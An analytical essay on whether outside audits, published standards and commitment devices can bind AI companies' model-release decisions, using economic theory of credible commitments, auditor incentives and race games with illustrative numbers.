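# Outside Audits and Published Standards as Ways to Bind AI Developers' Release Decisions

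## How AI releases are decided and how an outsider could bind them

After training and testing a model, an AI developer decides whether to make it available to the public, to selected customers or for wide use inside the company. For the most capable models, this release decision matters to many people besides the company's customers. A model that helps a chemist or a programmer may also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, and the people at risk have no say in the decision.

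Many developers have responded by publishing a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it promises to do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

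Whether such a pledge means much depends largely on what the company would lose by breaking it. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others have reason to believe it because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that either imposes such a loss for breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible. An outside audit or a published standard might serve as a commitment device, or it might leave the company as free as before.

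### Who decides, and on what tests

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its release procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). Every frontier model that the company plans to offer externally first goes through a set of automated evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. These evaluations look for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group then reads a report on the safeguards and recommends release, more testing or different conditions.

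The group has no veto. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, appoints the group's members and may decide without the group. The board can reverse that decision, and its safety committee has "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The news agency UNB reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it has ever used that power.

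Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar process. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees whose job is to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

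The company also chooses what to test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document that addresses Californian and European law, lists manipulation of public opinion among the severe risks, but OpenAI prefers to handle it mainly by monitoring after release. Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI describes that finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

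### Why an early release pays

A developer decides whether to release a model after it has paid for training, and it earns the money back only once customers can use the model. Its lead over rivals may last a few months, so a delay uses up the time when the model is worth most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest. The people who judge whether a system is too risky to release work for a company that is also pursuing speed and market position, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

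The harm from a release would fall largely on people outside the company. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm in its governance framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and most of the victims of such an incident would be neither shareholders nor customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a three-month delay would cost a company $1 billion, and that releasing now adds a 1% chance of a disaster that does $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the company should wait if everyone's losses are counted. But suppose the company could lose at most $20 billion, because it would be bankrupt after that or because courts could not trace the rest to it. Its own expected loss is then only $0.2 billion, less than the cost of the delay, so releasing now is the profitable choice even if nobody in the company is reckless or dishonest.

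The interests do overlap to a degree. A visible disaster would hurt the developer's sales and perhaps set back the whole industry, as Brundage and colleagues point out, citing the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Corporate law can also change what directors may consider. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must set aside stockholders' financial interests when they make safety and security decisions. Companies sometimes hold a model back. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). But that was the company's own choice, and an outsider who wants to rely on it making the same choice again needs some reason to expect that it will.

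### What outsiders do at present

An outside assessor is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or checks its practices. People use several terms loosely for this work, and the differences between them affect whether the work can bind anyone.

Evaluation is the most common form of outside involvement. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. Such an evaluation produces findings about the model, and the developer decides what to do with them.

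An audit goes further. It checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using information that the public does not have. METR's review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of sabotage comes close, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. (At the highest level an auditor could rule out deliberate deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.)

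Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a company or product meets a standard. OpenAI cites its ISO 27001 certification in its governance framework. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, so the certificate covers how well the company protects its data and models, but not whether a given model is too dangerous to release.

An external standard is a set of requirements published by someone other than the developer, which the developer did not write alone and cannot change alone. AEF-1, which several evaluation organisations have adopted, is a small example. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and says that one often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five days to evaluate Astra and got four. The standard made the shortfall visible but did not stop the release.

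Most outside work on AI models is of the first kind, or is plain advice. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and evaluators looked mainly at models and seldom at how companies manage risk. Under their own published policies, the companies decide whether to ask for outside work. OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it deems that a release warrants it and if testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue how large the risks from its models are and why they are acceptable. It commits to outside review of a report that covers sufficiently advanced models and withholds important information from the public. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism, except for confidential details. But their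 reviews are commentary, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days and which may arrive after the decision.

Outside evaluators are gaining more access to AI developers. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work with access close to that of employees, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Embedded evaluators will see more and can report more, but the company still decides what to release unless it has also given up some of that authority.

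### The five pieces of a promise

A developer might promise, "We will not release a model if an outside assessor finds that it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon." How firmly this would bind the developer depends on five things that the sentence leaves partly or wholly open.

| Piece | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what condition sets the promise off? | The model poses "a serious biological risk" | Novices using the model complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks, with a harmless stand-in organism, at twice the rate of novices without it |
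| Measurement: who tests for the condition? | An assessor of the company's choosing, with four days and ordinary user access | An assessor the company cannot replace, with 20 working days and a version of the model without its safeguards |
| Judgement: who says whether the result meets the condition? | The chief executive, who weighs the assessor's findings with other evidence | The assessor, whose written verdict is final |
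| Consequence: what must follow? | The company "will consider further safeguards" | No release, including wide internal use, until the assessor passes the model |
| Amendment: who may change the text? | The company, with effect from the same day | The company together with an outside body, after a year's notice |

The trigger in the invented promise is hard to write because nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they produce a weapon. Developers therefore use easier substitutes, such as written questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, and if the trigger is vague, the company can then argue that it hasn't been met. But a precise trigger based on a poor substitute may stop harmless models. Anthropic now writes that it cannot say in highly specific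 detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Measurement can fail even if no one falsifies a result. A model may look incapable because the testers had too little time, prompted it badly or lacked the right tools. The company usually controls the testers' time and access, and often chooses the assessor. This allows assessor shopping, in which the company chooses, or threatens to choose, the assessor most likely to give a favourable verdict. Auditor independence, which means that the assessor does not depend on the company for money, career prospects or access, protects against this.

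A company can promise to let an outsider measure what a model does while still judging for itself whether the results matter. An assessor may report that novices did 1.6 times as well with the model, and the company may then conclude that 1.6 is not "significant". Companies do sometimes reach conclusions that go against their own interests. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that this called for stronger safeguards. An outsider still had no way to compel OpenAI to reach that finding.

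The consequences set by these promises differ mainly in whether the company must stop or do more work. Under most frameworks, the company adds safeguards and then releases the model. This is often sensible, but someone still has to judge when the safeguards are good enough. The definition of "release" also matters, because a company that promises only to keep a model from the public can still use it across its own research staff.

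Amendment can undo the other four. If the company alone may rewrite the text, an independent assessor with a precise test and a final verdict binds it only until the next version. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. OpenAI changes its framework through the same process it uses for release decisions, which ends with the chief executive. There is a decent argument for keeping the text easy to change, since the tests are immature and a rule fixed today could tie a company to the wrong test for years. A company could still change the text if it first had to get an outsider's consent or give long notice.

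A company can get out of a promise by breaking it, amending it, reading it leniently, changing the assessor or changing the standard. It needs only one of these, so making one harder may just lead the company to use another.

### If-then commitments

These promises first spread as if-then commitments. The developer agrees that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or even development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer.

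Karnofsky's worked example resembles the invented promise above. It applies if a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person in the example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

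Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected such models within a year or two could sign the same text as people who expected them never to arrive. The second group thought they would have to do little besides run the tests. The first company policies of this type appeared in late 2023, and by mid-2024 sixteen companies had announced that they would write one.

Of the five pieces, the if-then form fixes the trigger and the consequence. It leaves open who measures, who judges and who may amend, and in the early policies the company mostly filled these roles itself. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought long-run success would likely depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. He also described an "escape clause" in such commitments that would let a company drop them if a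 rival without any was close to building a more capable model.

In 2026 Anthropic gave up the unilateral form of its commitment, and people argued about it in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One commenter said that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment at any time. A defender of the old policy replied that its text had stated the conditions for a pause very clearly, but granted that Anthropic could change the text. The two were discussing different parts of the policy, the power to amend it and the trigger for a pause. Readers who took the clear trigger as evidence that Anthropic could not freely amend the policy relied on an assurance the company never gave them in writing. Some of them may have received that assurance in conversation, since the first commenter reported that Anthropic employees had described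 the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions.

### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show when a profit-seeking company would keep a promise, but its assumptions about costs and rivals may not fit AI. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, such as who pays the auditor, though usually with small stakes and participants who know they are being studied. Field data from other industries come from real auditors with real money at risk, but those auditors check factories or accounts, where what they measure is better understood. Company policies, standards and laws show exactly what a developer has committed to on paper and how often those terms have changed, but not what it would do under pressure. Case reports from inside AI companies come closest to showing this, although they are few, recent and often written by the companies themselves or by assessors who depend on them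 for access.

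## The theory of binding promises, applied to a developer among rivals

Economists worked out much of the theory of binding promises from haggling. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Calling $16,000 a final offer does little good, since a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer can hold out for more. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows of the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

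Like the buyer, a developer can gain by giving up a freedom. Regulators may leave the developer alone, and researchers may prefer to work there, if they believe it will hold back a dangerous model. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right helps a company borrow, because few people would lend money to a company that could not be sued.

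The bet has a weakness that matters a great deal for outside audits. The third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays too much, and gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. So the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the third party does better to accept. Most contracts of this kind, Schelling concludes, just move the negotiation to another person, who may or may not be harder to persuade. A buyer could make bets with many people, so that it costs too much to bring them all round, or could deal with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. An auditor is in the third party's position. On the day of release the developer can ask it for an exception, and the answer depends on what the auditor would lose by agreeing. (An auditor that wants next year's contract has some reason to agree.)

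Vague terms also weaken a commitment. Schelling advises tying a threat to visible acts and leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because when the time comes both sides may prefer to find that the conditions for carrying it out have not been met. Someone who wants to back down will look for a reading of the original words that allows it. When nobody can observe the thing that matters, the agreement has to rest on something observable that roughly tracks it. For example, a firm that cannot measure a salesman's effort may pay him by his sales.

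### Why a sincere promise lapses

A developer may make a promise sincerely and still break it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains this with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the best choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when it is time to carry it out, even though the planner's goals and information have not changed.

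Kydland and Prescott prove the point in a two-period model. A government that decides afresh in period 2 takes people's period 1 choices as given and picks the policy with the best results from then on. The best overall plan also accounts for how people's expectations of the period 2 policy affect their period 1 choices. The government ignores this effect in period 2 because those choices can no longer change. The two plans coincide only if expectations don't affect period 1 choices, or if that effect makes no difference to welfare.

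For a developer, period 1 is the time before the model exists. A promise made then attracts staff, reassures customers and perhaps persuades a legislature to delay legislation. By the time the model is ready, the company has had these benefits, and it keeps them even if it breaks the promise by releasing the model. It can lose future benefits of the same kind, which is the main reason a company would keep a promise that nobody enforces. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem does not require policymakers to be "stupid or evil", and the same is true of executives.

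"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) recommends rules that are simple, so that everyone can see a departure, and slow to change except in emergencies. It suggests, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. A developer under such a rule could still rewrite its safety framework, but the new text would not apply to the model it was about to release. The developer would also have to choose the new text before knowing which model would benefit. Two years is a very long time in AI, but a shorter delay would have much the same effect as long as it outlasted the commercial advantage of a release.

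### Hostages

A company can also put up something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its word. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, analysed a supplier that must spend k on equipment useful for only one buyer. The buyer then learns how much the goods are worth and may cancel. If the supplier gets nothing for cancelled orders, it must recover k from the orders that go through, so it charges more, and the buyer cancels some orders that were worth filling. Suppose instead that the buyer posts a hostage worth h, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. If h equals k and the supplier values the hostage in full, the price falls, and the buyer takes delivery exactly when the goods are worth more than the remaining cost of making them.

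So the ideal hostage in this model lets the buyer cancel but makes the buyer bear the loss that cancelling causes. In the earlier invented example, a release does $2 billion of expected damage, of which the company bears only $0.2 billion. A hostage of $1.8 billion would make up the difference. The company would then wait if waiting cost it $1 billion, and release if waiting cost it $3 billion. Someone who wants the company never to release such a model would need a much larger hostage.

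If a promise is secured with cash, whoever collects the cash has a reason to contrive a breach. Williamson writes that a king who must hand over one of two daughters he loves equally as a hostage does better to offer the ugly one. Parisi (2017) defines a hostage as something worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, whereas both sides value collateral. The trade-off is that a hostage the holder does not value also fails to compensate the holder for a broken promise.

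Suppose a developer agrees to forfeit $1 billion if it releases a model against its auditor's verdict. If the auditor received the money, it would profit when it gave a harsh verdict and the developer defied it. If a rival received the money, it would have a reason to lobby the auditor. It would be safer to pay a victims' fund that has no say in the verdict. A company's reputation already works somewhat like the ugly princess, a hostage valued by the giver but not the holder, since a critic who destroys it does not get to keep it. But as Parisi points out, whoever relies on a hostage may find it hard to tell how much the giver values it.

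### A stricter delegate, and the power to overrule it

Another remedy comes from central banking. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, a government can push unemployment below its natural rate only by creating more inflation than people expect. Workers and firms see the temptation and build higher inflation into their contracts, so the country gets the inflation with no gain in jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about keeping inflation low than society does. Everyone knows that this banker is less tempted, so inflation falls. But when a large shock hits supply, the banker does too little to protect employment. The ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

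An auditor with the final say on releases would be a delegate of this type, one that cares more about harm and less about revenue than the executives do. By Rogoff's reasoning, the auditor should be strict, but not so strict that it blocks a model regardless of the benefits.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, restated a 1992 result that improves on the conservative banker. The government keeps the power to dismiss or overrule the banker but loses something by using it. In ordinary times the loss would exceed the gain, so the banker decides alone. When an extreme shock comes, the banker can see that the government would rather accept that loss than live with a strict policy, and gives way just far enough that overruling would no longer benefit the government. The government thus gets some flexibility when it most needs it, without ever having to overrule the banker. British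 law similarly lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances.

In an AI company, the board takes the place of the government and an auditor takes the place of the banker. Suppose that overruling the auditor would cost the company $400 million in resignations, lost customers and political trouble (all these figures are invented), and that the auditor wants a six-month delay. If each month of delay costs $50 million, the total is $300 million and the board accepts it. If a rival's launch raises the monthly cost to $150 million, the total is $900 million and the board overrules the auditor. An auditor that foresees this will ask for about two and a half months, which cost $375 million, and the board will agree. The public record will then show that the company has followed every recommendation, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the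 auditor is powerful or asks only for what the board will accept.

The power to overrule is also less attractive here than in monetary policy. Lohmann's government is tempted to overrule when the economy is in serious trouble, which is often when society wants a softer policy too. A board is most tempted when the release is most profitable, and profit has no particular connection with safety. For the power to serve the public, overruling would have to be easy when the auditor's test is faulty and hard when a rival has launched first. The result also assumes that somebody can correctly set both how strict the delegate is and how hard it is to overrule, which is a strong assumption for a central bank and a stronger one for an auditor of AI models.

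### The cheapest exit

A slow amendment rule, a hostage and a strict delegate all put a price on going back on a promise. Whether any of them works depends on what the other ways out cost. Let G be what the company gains by releasing now instead of doing what it promised. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the costs of the various exits, including penalties, lost trust and any revenue that the company forgoes while it waits for the exit to open. A company that weighs only these things will keep its promise only if

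G < min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

or in words, only if the cheapest exit costs more than the release is worth.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company gains $500 million by releasing. An open breach has a 60% chance of being discovered and would then cost $2 billion, so its expected cost is $1.2 billion. Amending the framework on the day of release costs $80 million, mostly from bad press and a few resignations. Reading the trigger leniently costs $150 million, because some outsiders will notice the leniency. Replacing the assessor with a milder one costs $200 million, including the cost of a few weeks' delay. The example leaves out changes to an external standard, which a company cannot make alone. Each column of the table adds one reform to those before it.

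| Cost of each exit, in $ millions | At first | Penalty for breach doubled | A year's notice for amendments | Assessor's verdict final | Assessor fixed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Amendment | 80 | 80 | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| Lenient reading | 150 | 150 | 150 | 900 | 900 |
| Change of assessor | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 700 |
| Cheapest exit | 80 | 80 | 150 | 200 | 580 |
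| Does the promise hold? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Doubling the penalty for an open breach, or even multiplying it by a hundred, achieves nothing while the company can amend the text for $80 million. Requiring a year's notice makes amendment too expensive, because the $500 million gain will be gone by the time the new text applies. The company then turns to a lenient reading of the text and, if that also becomes too expensive, to a new assessor. The promise holds only once all of these options cost more than $500 million. Even then, a lenient reading would pay if the gain passed $900 million. Amending the text or changing the assessor still would not, because the company would lose the larger gain while it waited.

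The 60% chance of detection is the chance that the test results become known, since anyone can see a public release but outsiders usually cannot see whether the model had met the trigger. An outside audit raises that chance. This increases the expected penalty for an open breach, and probably for a lenient reading too, but not for amending the promise, so even a competent and honest audit can fail to bind the company.

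Real executives don't know these costs precisely, and some would keep a promise simply because they had made it. The condition is also harder to meet than the table suggests, because a company can combine ways out of a promise, for instance by reading the trigger leniently and picking an assessor who will agree with that reading.

Companies also decide for themselves how far to commit. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argued that policymakers hold back from strong exchange-rate commitments because breaking them is so damaging. By the same logic, a developer that writes its own promise will tend to leave itself at least one easy way out, even if it is sincere. A developer that gives up ways out it could have kept offers outsiders some evidence that it expects to keep its word.

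### What rivals do to a promise

The gain from releasing depends on what other companies do. Suppose two companies each have a model that has met the trigger for holding back. If both hold back, each earns 4 (in hundreds of millions of dollars, again invented). If only one releases, it earns 5 and the other loses 3 as its customers leave. If both release, each earns 1. Without promises, each company does better by releasing, whether or not the other does, so both release and each earns 1 instead of 4. Schelling used a game of this form, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, to show why people need enforceable promises.

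Now let both companies promise to hold back, with a cheapest exit that costs 2. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A would gain only 1 by releasing, which is less than the exit cost of 2, so A keeps its promise. If B releases, A would gain 4 by releasing, which is more than the exit cost, so A breaks its promise. An exit cost above 4 would make A hold back in both cases. With an exit cost of 2, A's decision depends on the probability q that B will hold back. A does at least as well by holding back if 4q − 3(1 − q) is at least 3q − (1 − q), which requires q to be at least two-thirds.

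If both companies release, each ends up with −1 instead of the 1 it would have had without promises, so a company that doubts its rival has good reason not to make an unconditional promise. It might still make a conditional one, under which it holds back as long as the rival does and faces no penalty if the rival releases first. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, recommends this for steps that would be burdensome and ineffective for one company alone. It says a company should promise to take such a step if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and should explain how it could get that assurance.

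Getting the assurance is the hard part. The condition "unless a rival releases a comparable model" is itself a trigger that someone has to measure and judge. If the promising company does this alone, the condition becomes another clause it can interpret leniently. Some developers' published policies already have clauses about competitors. A company can see its rival's public releases, but it usually cannot see how the rival uses a model internally or whether that model would have failed the same tests. The company therefore needs a common test and an assessor with access to both companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of role for auditors between competing governments, which are unlikely to give each other deep access but might accept a neutral intermediary. Rival companies have similar reasons to deny each other access.

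The assessor also has to report in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a game of AI restraint between two countries in which the country behind has limited time to respond to a secret advance. This window equals the catch-up time minus the delay in putting a response into effect. For example, if catching up takes six months and putting a response into effect takes four, the window is two months, and an annual inspection would usually come too late.

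Better information can even make matters worse. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification calms the early stages, when neither side is close to a usable system. Near the end, the side that is behind learns from verification that its rival is about to win, and may then deploy an unsafe system first. The paper proposes pairing verification with a way of sharing the prize, so that coming second is less bad. This would mean raising the −3 in the payoff table.

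Several of these models concern states, whose incentives may be harsher than those of companies, since a company can still make money in second place. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a positive multiple of its rival's. Pausing to improve safety then lowers a country's security whenever the rival keeps going, and both end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much defecting first would raise a side's chance of winning, since the agreement with the smallest increase is the most stable.

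Schelling had two suggestions for parties who don't trust each other. If they act in turn, only the one that acts second needs to be able to bind itself, because the other can then safely go first. They can also split a large exchange into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat, but if they alternate small gifts, neither risks more than one small gift. Two developers could hold back releases in the same way, a few weeks at a time, with an outside check before each extension. This works only if neither can gain much by cheating on a single step.

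### A formal model of voluntary promises in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises between rivals. Two teams race through development steps towards a large prize, choosing at each step whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and keep a team at a speed of 1, while a team that skips them moves at a higher speed, s. At each step, the teams share a small income in proportion to their speed. A team that wins by skipping precautions has a probability p of a disaster, in which it loses everything it has gained.

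If the risk of disaster, p, is below 1 − 1/s, the two teams earn more when both skip precautions, and they do skip them. If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), they take precautions without outside pressure. The range between these values is a dilemma zone, where the teams would earn more if both were careful but drift towards carelessness. Han and colleagues mostly use a speed, s, of 1.5, which puts the dilemma zone between a 33% and a 78% risk of disaster. At a risk of 60%, ignoring the small sums and counting in units of the prize per step, two careful teams earn 0.5 each and two careless teams earn 0.3 each. If only one team is careless, it earns 0.6 and the other earns nothing.

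Han and colleagues then allow the teams to promise each other in advance that they will take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If a team promises and then skips precautions, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down, while a team that never promised goes unpunished. When the other team does the punishing, it loses some speed as well. Five strategies compete in a population of 100 teams, which tend to copy whichever strategies earn most:

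- careful teams that promise but never punish;
- careful teams that make no promises;
- cheats, which promise and then skip precautions;
- open risk-takers, which refuse to promise and skip precautions;
- punishers, which promise, take precautions if the other team promises too, punish cheats, and skip precautions against anyone who won't promise.

Open risk-takers came to dominate at low risk, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and careful teams without promises at high risk. Han and colleagues compared this voluntary scheme with one that punishes every team that skips precautions, whether or not it has promised. At low risk, if punishment slowed the punisher little and the punished team a lot, the second scheme suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited both teams. In the dilemma zone, it left more carelessness than the voluntary scheme if punishment was inefficient.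 Punishment by an institution gave similar results. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some cheats survived.

The punishers succeed because their promise is conditional. If another team refuses to promise, they skip precautions too, so that team gains no advantage over them. This is the best theoretical support for voluntary promises between rivals, but it depends on some generous assumptions. Teams notice violations and can act on them. A team cannot amend or reinterpret its promise, so its only way out is to break it and face a penalty. A disaster hurts only the team that caused it. When Han and colleagues call risk-taking collectively better, they count only the effects on the racers. If disasters also hurt bystanders, risk-taking would be desirable over a smaller range of conditions, and the freedom to refuse a promise would look less harmless.

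Han and colleagues also note that a vaccine maker cannot collect the prize until a regulator has approved the product, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy without approval. Where approval must come first, cutting corners may not win the race.

### When a binding rule does harm

A company that has removed every way out of a promise must keep it even if it was a mistake. Suppose a rule blocks any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test. Using invented figures again, suppose that blocking a dangerous model prevents $2 billion of expected damage, while blocking a harmless one deprives the public of $3 billion of benefits. The rule then does more good than harm only if the test is right about more than 60% of the models it blocks, and a company that writes the rule two years ahead can hardly know whether the test will be that accurate.

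Monetary economists take this objection seriously. Orphanides (1999), working at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that when discretion offers useful flexibility, adopting a rule is best only under certain circumstances. A company might also have reason to wait, since it can still adopt a rule later, when it knows more. But time inconsistency weakens the case for waiting, because the closer the company gets to a profitable release, the less it will want to bind itself.

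Lohmann gives the fullest account of how to get some of both. The people who design an institution cannot even list the events that might matter, a condition she calls deep uncertainty. They should therefore expect some departures from the rule to be justified, and they need an audience that can tell which ones. An audience cost is the punishment a government receives from voters, investors or other governments when it breaks its word. Voters can punish severely, but most of them cannot tell a good excuse from a bad one, and the experts who can have little power to punish. AI developers face the same split, since the people who understand an evaluation report can seldom hurt the company by leaving it.

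Her main example is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. From 1973 it announced a target for the money supply every year. It regularly missed the target, but it explained why to an audience of specialists, and its reputation did not suffer. Changing the bank's structure, including who made its decisions, was much harder. The regional state governments appointed most of its council and guarded that power, so a national government that wanted such a change faced delay and political damage.

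Lohmann compares good design to a German engineering idea, the *Sollbruchstelle*, a part that is cheap to replace and designed to break first to protect the rest of the machine. In a developer's promise, the individual test could be that part. Outside experts could replace a bad test at short notice and publish their reasons, while the company would have to give long notice and get someone else's consent to change the assessor or the consequence of a failed test. This would answer much of the objection that today's tests are immature, without making it easy for the company to escape its promise.

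Emergency exceptions are riskier. Economists who studied European exchange-rate pegs found that an escape clause can in principle improve on a rigid rule, but can also leave a country worse off than the rule would if people doubt the government's resolve. Similar doubts can arise between two developers. In the payoff table above, each holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. If each has an emergency exception and suspects that the other will use it, its confidence may fall below that level before any emergency occurs.

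## The theory of auditors who are paid by those they check

An outside assessor can hold a developer to its promise only if it is willing to give an unwelcome verdict. Economists have studied this problem mostly in financial auditing and credit rating, where the company under examination usually chooses the examiner and pays the bill. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

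audit quality = P(auditor finds the fault) × P(auditor reports it, having found it)

An auditor that finds 80% of serious faults but reports only half of those has a quality of 40%. Finding a fault depends mainly on skill, time and access, while reporting it depends on what the auditor gains or loses by doing so. These incentives also have some effect on finding, because searching takes effort and outsiders can't easily tell how hard an auditor has searched. An auditor that expects to keep quiet about faults therefore has little reason to look for them. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) builds its model of rating agencies around this unobservable effort.

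The value of an AI assessor's work depends on how many faults it finds and what share of those it reports, and a change that improves one can harm the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor with an ordinary user's access finds 40% of serious faults and reports 90% of those. If the developer gives it deep access, it finds 80%. But if it then reports only 45% of those for fear of losing that access, it reports 36% of all serious faults, the same as before.

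### A certificate that reveals little

A certifier that sells its verdicts decides how much to reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. Even though it reveals so little, it can take a large share of the gains from trade.

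For example, suppose goods are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100, sellers know what theirs are worth, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If the certifier publishes each good's exact quality, its most profitable fee is $25. Only sellers whose goods are worth more than $50 will pay, so it earns an average of $12.50 per seller. Now suppose it gives everyone who pays the same certificate, which tells buyers nothing about quality, and buyers assume that a good without one is worthless. Every seller then needs the certificate, and certified goods sell for the average of $50. The certifier can charge almost $50, earning about four times as much per seller as before.

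This result depends on a single certifier that can commit to a disclosure rule, and on buyers who treat a missing certificate as bad news. AI assessment partly meets these conditions. A developer that has publicly pledged to work with an outside evaluator needs one, whatever the evaluator reveals. Few organizations can test the most capable models, so each has some market power. But there is more than one, and Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

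A larger difference concerns the buyers, who in these models care about hidden quality because they will own the good. Most victims of an AI disaster would not be customers, so customers have little reason to pay extra for a safety certificate. Demand for honest safety verdicts would have to come mostly from governments, insurers, employees or the public.

Pass/fail verdicts are common elsewhere. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue them, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. An assessor that did this for an AI model would hide how close the model came to failing, which another expert would need to know to check the verdict. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out one advantage of vagueness, which is that nobody has a reason to bribe the certifier for a better certificate if every certificate looks the same. But such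 a certificate also gives producers no reason to improve what they make.

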